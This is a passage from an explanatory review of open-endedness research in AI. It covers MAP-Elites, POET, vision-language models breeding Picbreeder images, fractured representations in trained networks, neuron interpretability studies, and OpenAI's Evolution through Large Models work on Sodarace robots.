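2. The algorithm picks the light robot at random and mutates it. The result has four legs and a speed of only 0.1, but its cell is empty, so it stays.
3. A mutation of the heavy robot produces another heavy robot with four legs. Its speed is 0.4, so it loses to the one already in that cell.
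4. A mutation of the slow, light robot with four legs gives it six legs and a speed of 0.7, which fills another empty cell.
5. A mutation of the robot with six legs removes two of them but keeps its better gait. Its speed is 0.9, so it replaces the slow robot from step 2.

The grid now looks like this:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs | 0.3 | empty |
| Four legs | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Six legs | 0.7 | empty |

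An algorithm that kept only the two fastest robots would have thrown away the design from step 2, which was the ancestor of the fastest robot in the grid. MAP-Elites kept that design because it compares each robot only with others of the same kind. The grid also limits aimless search, since a useless design stays in a cell only until the algorithm finds a better one for that cell.

The grid has disadvantages too. The user has to guess which features will matter, and six features with ten divisions each already produce a million cells. A fixed grid also ends one kind of novelty, because once every cell is full the algorithm can only improve what it has.

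### Inventing problems along with solutions

A system might keep going longer if it could also invent new problems. Stanley later moved to Uber, where he and others built the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET. *Enhanced POET* (Clune and Stanley, 2020) describes both the original system and its successor. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, usually starting with one walker on a very easy course. From time to time it makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones. It rejects those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, keeps the most novel of the rest, and trains a walker on each. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, and a walker that does better than the one training there replaces it.

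These transfers let a skill from one course help with another. When the Uber researchers applied the same training algorithm directly to difficult courses that POET had solved, it almost always failed. It also failed when they led up to the target with steadily harder courses. These failures are good evidence that the route to a solution matters. But as with the skull, the targets were things the system had already achieved, so the result doesn't show that POET could solve a difficult course that someone chose in advance.

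The original POET could vary only a few features of its courses, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. Enhanced POET generates its courses with networks like those in Picbreeder, which can produce almost any shape of ground. It also needs a new way to tell whether two courses are different, so it compares how the walkers rank on them. If walker A beats B and B beats C on every existing course, a course on which C comes first probably poses a new kind of challenge, whatever it looks like.

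To check whether the system was still making progress, the researchers introduced a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers from the run so far, and if the system eventually solves it. This excludes flat ground late in a run, which earlier walkers can already cross, and impossible cliffs, which no walker will ever get past.

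The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Clune and Stanley blame the small set of obstacles, which left few new challenges to invent. Enhanced POET's count kept rising to the end of the experiment, but they claim only that it sustains innovation for longer, since a finite run can't show that a process will never stop. Every course is also still a strip of ground for the same kind of two-legged body. ANNECS doesn't measure whether a new course is interesting, a judgment that Picbreeder left to people.

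### Vision-language models in place of people

In May 2026, Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They rebuilt the site's software and ran ten copies of a model in parallel, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, a copy saw 100 images from the shared archive and started from one of them or from random networks. It then chose parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one image with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the published images. Each run produced 2,000 images, and the researchers ran each setting six times. They compared the results with 9,758 images people had published on the original site.

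One measure took 1,824 names of common objects and calculated how closely the best image in the archive matched each name. Two others measured how widely the archive spread, first by the appearance of the images and then by the meaning of automatically written captions. Higher is better in every column:

| Who chose the images | Match to objects | Visual spread | Caption spread |
|---|---|---|---|
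| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the model came much closer to people than to random choice in producing images that matched objects, but its images were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice. It repeatedly chose the same subjects, and an archive could contain dozens of slight variations on one fox or fishbone. Other researchers have found similar repetition in models' writing. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and often kept producing mushrooms.

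Making a quarter of the selections random increased variety without making the objects harder to recognise. When half or more were random, the images became less recognisable.

Memory had a less consistent effect. A model that saw only the current 15 images often published duplicates. Showing it one previous step raised all three scores, but showing it ten led to lower scores and many nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model could see its whole session. However, the prompt in that setting also included an instruction to explain how the image differed from earlier ones, so memory may not have caused the recovery.

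To imitate a crowd, Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 personality descriptions, such as a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke. With only ten personalities, each model tended to stick to its own kind of image, and one that liked terracotta published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 1,000, the captions were slightly more varied than those for the human images. But between 10 and 20 percent of the models' images were noisy patterns that looked like nothing in particular. A captioning model can describe noise in many different ways, so I would not count that score as a win for the models.

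Earle and colleagues judge the human archive to be more evocative and diverse, and say that people took bolder steps. In one human lineage, the published images go from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A model reached a similar car from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. This comparison rests on looking at examples, because none of the measures captures the size of a step. Session length may explain some of the difference. The models' sessions were fixed at 20 generations, while people could continue for as long as they liked, and one session lasted 765. Two neighbouring images in a human lineage can therefore be many more generations apart.

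The models also had different instructions from Picbreeder's users, who could choose whatever images they liked. Earle and colleagues describe the models as having no explicit objective, but the prompt told them to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. If Lehman and Stanley are right about objectives, that instruction could have made the models more cautious, since it gave them a reason to reject strange images that might have led to interesting ones.

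## Whether ordinary training produces poor internal representations

Picbreeder's networks are small enough for researchers to see how each one draws its picture. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Stanley, Lehman and colleagues compared some of them with networks that had learned to draw the same pictures by ordinary training. They propose that training towards one fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", while open-ended search can produce "unified factored" ones. If large language models also have fractured entangled representations, they could answer familiar questions well but struggle to build anything new from what they have learned.

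### What fracture and entanglement mean

A network's representation of an idea is the way its internal parts encode it. The representation is fractured if the network encodes the idea separately in several places when it could have encoded it once and reused it. It is entangled if parts that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues use counting as an example. A network that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another has a fractured concept of counting, and if the type of object affects the total, the concept is entangled too.

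A symmetrical picture makes the difference easy to see. Let $x$ be a pixel's horizontal position, with zero in the middle, and $y$ its height. One network might ignore the sign of $x$ and compute the colour as

$$f(x,y) = g(|x|,\, y)$$

The two halves then match whatever $g$ is, and a change to $g$ that widens one eye also widens the other. A second network might learn a separate function for each half:

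$$f(x,y) = \begin{cases} L(x,y) & x < 0 \\ R(x,y) & x \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

It can draw exactly the same picture, but a change to $L$ affects only the left side.

A factored representation also has separate parts for separate features, such as the eyes and the jaw. Kumar and colleagues point out that factoring is more than compression. The shortest description of one skull might have no separate control for the jaw, because a still picture doesn't need one.

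### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main experiment uses the skull image that Picbreeder's users bred. The connections in the skull network form an irregular web, and some skip several layers. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train this structure from random weights (connection strengths). Kumar and colleagues therefore converted the network into a standard layered one, in which each neuron receives input only from the layer before. Where a value had to skip layers, they added neurons that pass it along unchanged. The converted network performs the same computation as the original, so the layered structure can hold a tidy solution.

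They then gave a copy of the layered network new random weights and trained it to draw the skull. At each of 100,000 steps, gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared error in colour over the pixels of a 256 by 256 image. The resulting image looked identical to the original.

Each neuron computes one number for every pixel, so its full behaviour can be shown as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way. Different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the pictures are distinct, and the rest are repeats. The trained network has many more distinct pictures, most of them irregular patches, and only its final output, after 12 layers, is symmetrical.

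Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights to see how the skull changed. In the evolved network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. The researchers picked examples that showed both networks at their best and published all the others. They found similar results with networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one the stem's colour changes along with the background's.

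The difference between the networks seems real, even allowing for order in the trained network that is spread across several neurons. Such order could be missed by examining neurons one at a time. If one neuron encodes height plus width and another encodes height minus width, each looks muddled, but together they encode both quantities cleanly. Kumar and colleagues looked for this kind of order with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the neurons' activity varies most, and the patterns became only slightly tidier. Changing groups of weights in random directions also produced meaningful variations of the evolved skull but meaningless distortions of the trained one.

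The cause of the fracturing is less clear, because the two networks differ in more than whether they had a target. NEAT, Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, starts with very small networks and adds parts gradually, while gradient descent began with the full layered structure and every connection active. When Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to copy Picbreeder images, the networks that succeeded had more neurons and connections than the originals. This is some evidence that the target is the cause, although a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

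The choice of pictures is a smaller problem. All three are well-known successes and so may not be typical, but Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found that factored representations were common on Picbreeder.

### Why fracture might limit new ideas

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to harm generalization, because a rule learned in one context would not carry over to others. They also expect less creativity, because small changes to a fractured representation of a face would produce a damaged face instead of a different one. Continual learning, or adding new skills over time, would become harder because each change would undo regularities that the network seemed to have learned.

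The weight experiments are only indirect evidence for these harms. They change one weight at a time in a network that already draws its picture, whereas learning a new picture would change many weights together. A more direct test would train both skull networks to draw a second face and compare how long they took.

The proposed cause is the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps, long before they looked like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry. Pretraining exposes a language model to arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Kumar and colleagues suggest it may therefore develop crude arithmetic just for calculus problems before its general arithmetic is good enough to use. They doubt that reordering the data would fully solve this, since nobody could work out the right order for everything people write about.

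They accept that more data may eventually merge the duplicates, but they argue that new scientific hypotheses and new kinds of art appear in very little data. Fracture should therefore be worst at the edge of human knowledge, where original ideas would be most useful. This is plausible, but fracture could also be mildest there, because a handful of examples gives training little opportunity to build separate mechanisms. A model might instead handle a rare subject by reusing what it learned from common ones.

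### From one picture to a language model

The skull network is a poor guide to large models in one respect: it was trained on a single picture, so a general concept of symmetry would not have helped it, whereas a language model's training data includes addition in many settings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry once and reuse it, but they leave the experiment to future work.

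Their evidence from large models consists mostly of inconsistent behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials when asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. It could also replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. The comparison between numbers and words is not quite fair, because replacing a word can make the rest of the sentence ungrammatical, as when "I" becomes "you" before "am", while replacing a number in a list cannot.

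GPT-4 got the animal sums right. Kumar and colleagues reply that it may have unified its arithmetic, or may have seen enough examples to cover more cases, just as the trained network produces a perfect skull despite its poor internal representation. The reply is reasonable, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so this kind of behaviour can't settle the question.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, designed an experiment to measure duplication. They made up to eight copies of a model's vocabulary, so that "apple" was a different token in each copy, with no initial connection between them. Each training passage used one copy. The copies had identical statistics, so a model could in principle learn English once and apply it to all of them.

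The models mostly failed to do this. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss as a model with one vocabulary. With more copies, the loss also levelled off at a higher value, in models of up to about a billion parameters. The disadvantage disappeared when every copy of a word started with the same internal values, even though training could still change each copy separately, so the structure of the models was not the cause.

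Howe and Wingate then added translations to the training data, each presenting the same passage in two different copies. The models quickly learned to translate between copies almost perfectly, but in most settings they still learned each copy separately. In the largest model, with eight copies, translations helped when they made up half of the training data but not when they made up a quarter.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can miss a unified solution that exists and would reduce the loss. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens in practice, because real languages share names, numerals and parts of words, and the experiment removed all these clues. When Howe and Wingate trained small models on several real languages, the models shared some of what they learned across languages. But when they trained models on biographies and on questions about the same people, the two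 formats interfered so much that keeping them completely separate would have worked better.

### When a network finds the general rule

The philosopher David Freeborn calls the tendency towards disconnected knowledge the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Freeborn (2026) gives three reasons for it in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*: a patchwork of local rules can fit data in many ways, gradient descent usually finds one of these first, and nothing pushes the network to reorganise once its predictions are good enough.

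Freeborn's main example of an exception is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers trained a small transformer on some of the possible sums. It first memorised them and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent, an effect called grokking. The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations, which gave it one procedure for every sum. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is a turn of 300 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which ends in the same place as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

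According to Freeborn, this required both a simple rule that the network could represent and steady pressure towards simpler solutions. The pressure came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, the network kept memorising. Language models have no such pressure specific to arithmetic, and they often add using a collection of rules of thumb instead.

Howe and Wingate's results partly support this account. Weight decay alone made almost no difference to their models, but in a small model trained mostly on translations, it reduced the number of copies needed for unification from eight to six. Such pressure seems to help only when the data also contain a clue to the shared structure. However, their models were short of capacity, so a unified solution would have lowered the training loss. The lack of pressure may therefore matter less than how hard such a solution is to find.

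The clock example also weakens the claim that fixed objectives are the problem, because that network had a fixed objective throughout training. Kumar and colleagues trained the skull network on colour error alone, so on Freeborn's account nothing pushed it to become simpler. Repeating their experiment with weight decay would take little compute and would test whether the fixed objective or the lack of pressure toward simplicity caused the fracture.

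### What clean neurons can show

Some recent studies have found more order inside large models than researchers expected. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that this probably results from fractured, entangled circuits. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that such neurons are much rarer than people thought. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The figures depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job.

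In Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers could at first make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. When the architecture was changed but the size and training data stayed the same, they could make sense of 99 to 100 percent. Gradient descent towards a fixed objective can therefore produce neurons that researchers understand.

Other studies have reached similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons give as sparse a description of a model as features extracted with a second network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in another Qwen model have one function or one that clearly dominates, though some do have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap,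 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer.

These results are evidence against entanglement, but clean neurons would not refute fracture. A model with one neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples would have clean neurons but no general concept of counting. Kumar and colleagues describe a real case in a network trained on the board game Othello. One of its rules applies only when someone has just played on square A4 and the next two squares are occupied. The rule is easy to understand, but it is the kind of narrow rule that makes up a patchwork.

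A few of the findings bear on fracture but don't settle the question. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", so it came to connect two forms of one idea. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons might hold several copies of the fact, or each might supply a different part of it.

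The number of active neurons doesn't show whether a model's internal representations are poor. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although their share of all neurons fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The extra neurons could be duplicating work or representing finer distinctions.

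### Measuring reuse in a large model

To test for fracture, researchers need to measure how much a model reuses. Howe and Wingate propose comparing three matched training runs: one on a single form of the data, one on all forms together, and one on all forms with separate vocabularies. If the losses on the first form are $\ell_{\text{one}}$, $\ell_{\text{joint}}$ and $\ell_{\text{separate}}$, the result can be written as

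$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{separate}} - \ell_{\text{joint}}}{\ell_{\text{separate}} - \ell_{\text{one}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model shares as much as possible, 0 means that it shares nothing, and a negative score means that the forms interfere. For example, losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5 give an $s$ of 0.6. But measuring $s$ would require three full training runs, which is very expensive for a leading model.

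Researchers could test whether a finished model uses the same neurons for a skill in different contexts. They would choose one skill, such as adding small numbers, and test it in recipes, calculus, computer code and several languages. They would then disable the neurons that matter most for addition in recipes and measure how much addition suffers elsewhere. If accuracy fell by 60 points in recipes and 55 in calculus, the model would probably be using the same neurons for both. If it fell by only 5 points in calculus, the neurons would be mostly separate. A control task that involves reading and copying the same numbers would show whether the damage was specific to addition, and unrelated tasks would reveal entanglement, where the disabled neurons also support other skills.

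The settings should range from very common to very rare in the training data. Kumar and colleagues' argument implies that reuse falls as settings become rarer, but if the model applies what it learned in common settings to rare ones, reuse would stay high. Researchers could then teach the model a new operation in one setting and test it in the others. If skills with little reuse also transferred poorly, fracture would be causing the harm that Kumar and colleagues expect.

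Even that would not show that open-ended search is the remedy. To show this, researchers would need to compare two large models with equal scores, one of them trained by a more open-ended process. Kumar and colleagues say there is no definitive candidate yet for combining such a process with gradient descent at that scale.

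## The open-endedness team at OpenAI and Evolution through Large Models

Several years before the work on fractured representations, Stanley led a team at OpenAI that tried to combine open-ended search with a trained language model. The team used a language model to edit computer programs and an evolutionary algorithm to select which edits to keep. They wanted to produce training data on a subject that the model's existing training data didn't cover.

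### Who was on the team

Stanley left Uber and his university post in 2020 to lead open-endedness research at OpenAI. Lehman was there by February 2021, when Qiu and Albrecht (2021) introduced him in *Joel Lehman, OpenAI* as a research scientist working on open-endedness, reinforcement learning and AI safety. According to Stochastic Labs' short biography, *Joel Lehman*, he co-led the team.

The rest of the membership is harder to establish. The team's best-documented work is *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, June 2022), which describes a method called ELM. Its other authors are Cathy Yeh, Jonathan Gordon, Kamal Ndousse and Stanley. All six did the work at OpenAI, though Ndousse had moved to the AI company Anthropic by the time the paper came out. They also thank Glenn Powell for ideas in team meetings. Some of these people may have belonged to other groups, however.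 Jeff Clune, who co-invented MAP-Elites, was at OpenAI in the same period. *Jeff Clune CV* lists a post as research team leader from 2020 to 2022, but the paper's acknowledgements mention him only for feedback and discussion, so he may well have led a different team.

### A subject without training data

Lehman and colleagues wanted a model that could invent something suited to its surroundings. They chose Sodarace, a simulated two-dimensional world in which people build robots from point masses and springs. Some springs lengthen and shorten rhythmically, which makes the robot move. Given a terrain, the finished model would write a Python program describing a robot able to cross it.

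Reinforcement learning alone would run into the zero-reward barrier, because a model that has never seen a Sodarace design would almost never write a valid one. Training on examples first would fix this, except that nobody had a collection of Sodarace robots written in Python. Lehman and colleagues therefore split the work into three stages:

1. Search for a large variety of working robots on flat ground.
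2. Train a language model on the programs that describe them.
3. Use reinforcement learning to teach the model which robot suits which terrain.

Genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes and selection, can in principle carry out the search in the first stage without any data. Its weakness is that randomly changing a single character can stop a program from running, whereas a small adjustment to a neural network's weights usually has a small effect. Researchers also usually have to decide in advance which functions and variables the evolved programs can use.

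### Edits that resemble a programmer's

ELM replaces the random changes with changes written by a language model. When programmers save a new version of a file on a site such as GitHub, the site stores a "diff", a record of the lines they removed and added, along with a short message describing the change. Two other researchers, Alex Ray and Sam McCandlish, had already trained models on these records. A diff model receives a file and a message and predicts the diff. The training loss counts only the tokens of the diff, so the model learns how people change code rather than how to reproduce the file.

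The diff model in the main experiments had 300 million parameters. It served as the mutation operator, taking as input a program and one of three messages: "Changed make_walker function" 40 percent of the time, and "Changed parameters in make_walker function" or "Small change to make_walker function" 30 percent of the time each.

To compare the diff model with ordinary mutation, Lehman and colleagues had both repair a short function called 4-Parity. The function adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The researchers introduced up to five bugs. Four each misnamed an input, and the fifth changed the 2 to a 3. Each method had to fix all the bugs present in one step.

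Ordinary mutation succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs increased, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. Independent random changes should behave this way. If a mutation had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing any given bug, it would fix five together about once in 3.2 million attempts. The diff model could fix all five. Its success rate held steady when the only bugs were wrong names, but dropped when the researchers added the fifth bug, which needed a different kind of correction.

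The ability to make several changes at once matters because selection often can't reward a partial repair. A Python program with one wrong name stops with an error, just as it does with four, so an evolutionary algorithm that has to fix the names one at a time gets no signal that it is making progress.

The comparison gives the diff model an advantage over ordinary mutation. The model was given the message "Fixed bugs", and the function included a sentence saying what it should return, which ordinary mutation cannot use. Parity is also a standard exercise, so the model had probably seen many correct versions. The result is good evidence that a language model can make coordinated edits to familiar code, but Sodarace was supposed to be unfamiliar. Other OpenAI models did better on the same bugs when given a suitable prompt or an instruction to edit the code, so the diff model was not essential.

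### Searching for robots

Each run of the search started from one hand-written program, or seed, whose robot could barely move. The simplest seed places four masses in a square and a fifth in the middle, joined by five passive links and three oscillating springs. Another seed arranges masses in a circle. The other two place masses on a grid and connect them according to mathematical functions of their positions, much as Picbreeder's networks compute colours from coordinates. In one of these, evolution could also rewrite the code that builds the grid.

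MAP-Elites sorted the robots into a grid of 1,728 cells, with 12 divisions each for height, width and mass. At each step it picked a stored program, the diff model edited that program, and the simulator measured how far the new robot travelled on flat ground. Each run consisted of 2,000 rounds of 512 edits, or 1,024,000 evaluations, and the researchers did three runs from each seed.

Most runs filled a large share of the grid. Runs that began with the square were slower because a heavy robot needs many connected squares, and the programs first had to develop loops or nested function calls to build them.

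After an initial series of runs, Lehman and colleagues trained the diff model further on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted. It then wrote more edits that ran without errors, and new runs reached more cells and scored higher on a combined measure of quality and diversity,

$$\text{QD} = \sum_{c} f(x_c)$$

where $x_c$ is the best robot in cell $c$ and $f$ is the distance it travels. Preliminary attempts to train the diff model a second time brought diminishing returns, so there was no sign that the operator would keep improving itself.

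Robots from the circular seed travelled farther on average than those from the other seeds, but many relied on chaotic motion, where a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different path. These robots seemed to work only on the flat ground where they had evolved, and early tests suggested that including them seriously harmed the third stage, so the researchers left them out. Lehman and Stanley had long warned that a score can reward the wrong starting points, and the score used here did so even though it also took account of variety.

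At first, the grid seed whose construction code could evolve also produced chaotic robots. The researchers then trained the diff model on robots from the other grid seed, whose construction code was fixed. After that, the evolvable seed produced robots that were steadier, like those examples, and also scored higher.

### Training a model on the results

Nine runs supplied the data for the second stage, three from each of the remaining seeds. The paper describes producing a whole data set from "a single mediocre starting example", which is true of each run but not of the collection. For every cell, the researchers found the best distance $f^*_c$ from any run. They then kept each program $x$ that had ever entered the cell and met the condition

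$$f(x) \ge \tau f^*_c$$

This left 280,000 programs with $\tau$ at 0.5 and 95,000 with $\tau$ at 0.8. The standard varies by cell because some shapes, such as tall, narrow, light ones, are slow on flat ground but may be the best choice elsewhere. The larger set averages about 160 programs per cell, many of them probably close variants, each slightly better than the last. Keeping only the final robot in each cell gave 13,000 programs, too few for reliable training in the third stage.

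Lehman and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and about 700 million parameters on these programs. A sample of 1,024 robots from a trained model was about as good and as varied as 1,024 drawn from the data. A model could do this by memorising, so they also gave the models the first half of each of three programs from runs outside the training data. One described a wheel, and the others described robots the researchers called a galloper and a runner. Each model wrote 1,024 endings for each program, and the researchers compared the best resulting robot with the original.

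Larger models generally did better, but with no clear improvement beyond 85 million parameters. A model with 300 million parameters that had not first learned to write ordinary code did much worse and never produced a valid wheel. The wheel was the most demanding of the three tests because it came from the circular seed, which had contributed nothing to the training data. But the tests were lenient, because half a program reveals much of the design and only the best of 1,024 attempts counted. Many endings for the galloper and the runner also produced robots that differed from the originals in build or movement.

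Less formal experiments showed clearer limits. When the researchers added each robot's measurements to its program, a model learned to write robots of a requested size. It could also produce robots in a range of sizes that the researchers had removed from the training data, but it struggled to do so on request. Another model learned to predict how far a robot would travel, but little of what it learned applied to a new kind of design. On robots from the circular seed, the correlation between its ranking and the true one was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

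### Matching the robot to the terrain

In the third stage, a second network converts a terrain into a vector, which the language model treats like an extra token in front of the program. The probability of every token in the program therefore also depends on the terrain.

The researchers tried two versions of the second network. One learned a separate vector for each terrain, so it could not handle a terrain it had not been trained on. The other computed the vector from a picture of the terrain, which would in principle work for any terrain.

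In early experiments, models tended to produce a single robot that did reasonably well on only some terrains. Lehman and colleagues therefore picked sets of terrains on which no single robot could succeed every time. Every run included a wall on the left and a wall on the right. No robot that the models produced could climb either wall, so the model needed a different design for each. The third terrain was either a tunnel, which only low robots could enter, or bumpy ground, where robots that were fast on flat ground tended to fail.

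Training lasted for 100 rounds of 1,024 robots each, with distance travelled as the reward. The models usually ended up with one design per terrain, which did well on that terrain and failed on the others. In most cases, the average robot from the trained model went about as far as, or farther than, the best of 1,024 robots drawn from the data or from the second-stage model.

That comparison is between one model's typical attempt and another's best of 1,024, so most of the gain could be the sharpening that Yue and colleagues later described in mathematics. But some of the gain went beyond sharpening, because with the larger, lower-quality data set, the version with separate vectors beat the best robots sampled from any earlier stage. Training with the smaller set produced little or no improvement over the data.

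Training in the last stage was also sometimes unstable, more often in the version that used pictures, and the reported averages leave out a small number of failed runs. In another experiment, the researchers used tunnels of many heights, hoping that the model would write taller, faster robots for taller tunnels. It wrote the same robot every time, even though that robot could not get through all the tunnels.

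### How far the system went beyond its data

By the end, a language model could write working robots for several terrains, although nobody had given it a collection of them to learn from. This is a stronger result than a novel combination of words because the simulator tested every robot. It is probably also a novel capability, but the paper doesn't report how often the original code model could write a working robot when shown only the interface and a seed.

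The subject was less foreign to the model than it sounds. At first, programs described a robot by filling in a data structure directly, and the diff model's edits were less useful. The researchers then wrote a small Python class with one command for adding a mass and another for adding a spring, so that a robot's description would look more like ordinary code. The seed programs added more human knowledge, including ready-made functions for drawing squares and circles. Sodarace had also had an online community since 2000, so the model's training data may have included material about it, even if not in this format. In the abstract of a later talk, also titled *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman wrote more cautiously of a domain with "very little training data".

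It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the search. The paper says that neither the model nor conventional evolution could have produced anything close to these results alone, but its only direct comparisons with ordinary mutation were bug-fixing tests. Paul Szerlip and Stanley had evolved running and jumping Sodarace creatures by 2015, using an encoding designed for the purpose, and ELM's two grid seeds imitate that encoding. ELM added a way to search through ordinary Python without designing a special language first. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later used language models to edit programs in a similar way.

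At each stage, the models were weak outside their most recent training data. The system made progress because the search found working robots and the researchers then trained on them, which shifted the training distribution. The simulator supplied the information that the original data lacked, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

However, the search did not reliably make any particular discovery. In earlier experiments it found a wheel that did so well on bumpy ground that the reinforcement learning runs consistently selected it, but the wheel never reappeared in the runs used for the final results.

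### Inventions that make room for more inventions

Beyond walking robots, Lehman and colleagues were aiming for open-endedness. They call a process weakly open-ended if it produces new and interesting things for a while and then levels off, and strongly open-ended if it never levels off. The products of a strongly open-ended process would still be getting more interesting after a million years. Lehman and colleagues say that no algorithm comes close to this, and they count even Enhanced POET as weakly open-ended. In an interview for SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (2022), Stanley estimated that existing systems stay interesting for a few days or perhaps a couple of weeks.

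Lehman and colleagues attribute the plateaus to the environment. A simulated world offers a limited range of experiences, which even an excellent search will eventually exhaust. They argue that human civilisation escapes this limit because people leave behind inventions that change what the next inventor can do. They call these inventions detached conditional things, or DCTs. "Detached" means the invention, such as a house, exists apart from its maker and can outlast them, unlike a wing. "Conditional" means the maker designed it in response to something they observed. For example, doors made keys worth inventing, and keys made lock picks worth inventing.

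An artificial world could work the same way if its inhabitants could make things of unlimited complexity and leave them there. Lehman and colleagues suggest using programs as the medium, because code can describe almost any artifact, from a chip layout to instructions for a 3D printer. The third stage of ELM was meant to be a first version of such an inventor, which takes a terrain as input and writes a program in response.

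The Sodarace experiment did not test the theory, because no robot became part of another robot's terrain. A test would need robots that could leave objects behind, such as ramps or bridges, and a comparison world that erased these objects after each trial. If new designs kept appearing only in the world where the objects remained, that would be good evidence for DCTs.

Biological evolution is a difficulty for any claim that open-endedness requires such inventions, since it continued for billions of years before inventions such as doors existed. Organisms change each other's surroundings, as when trees create a canopy for other species to live in, but they don't design those changes in response to what they see. Lehman and colleagues claim only that open-endedness accelerates once DCTs exist.

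A changing world may not be enough for open-endedness either, because an inventor could respond to every new problem with a slight variation on the same design. The tunnel experiment gave a small sign of this, since the model stopped adapting once it had a robot that was good enough for most tunnels. Lehman and colleagues hope that no single design would stay good enough for long in a constantly shifting environment.

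Stanley also said in the SuperDataScience interview that he thinks evolution's products are interesting partly because living things have to build working copies of themselves, which is extremely hard. If every organism above a certain mass received offspring automatically, evolution could end up producing only large, inert blobs. He expects the safety of open-ended systems to depend on constraints too, though tighter constraints leave less room for exploration.

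### Leaving OpenAI

Stanley had recently left OpenAI when that interview came out on 20 September 2022, three months after the paper. He said that readers' responses to *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, his 2015 book with Lehman, had persuaded him to start a company to help people make fortunate discoveries. The company became Maven, a social network designed to encourage chance encounters instead of rewarding popularity. Lehman had also left OpenAI by about the same time. The Gradient's podcast episode on the paper, *Joel Lehman*, introduces him as "formerly of OpenAI".

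Both now work at Lila Sciences, a company trying to automate scientific research. In a profile that Lila Sciences published in September 2026, Lehman said that Uber and OpenAI had treated open-endedness as "an interesting side quest". The profile promoted the company's own team, and Lehman had a reason to compare his former employers unfavourably with his current one. But he had also co-led the work at OpenAI, so he was in a good position to know how much it mattered there.

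## Open-endedness research at Google DeepMind and newer companies

While Stanley's team was evolving robots at OpenAI, researchers at DeepMind were generating large numbers of games for AI agents to play. They hoped that an agent with enough practice on different games would also cope with unfamiliar ones.

### Training on generated games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a simulated 3D playground. Each task combines a landscape, some coloured objects, a goal and often one or two other players. A goal consists of simple conditions $\phi$, such as "near the purple sphere" or "holding the black cube", grouped into one or more options. The reward at each moment, when the world is in state $s$, is

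$$r(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

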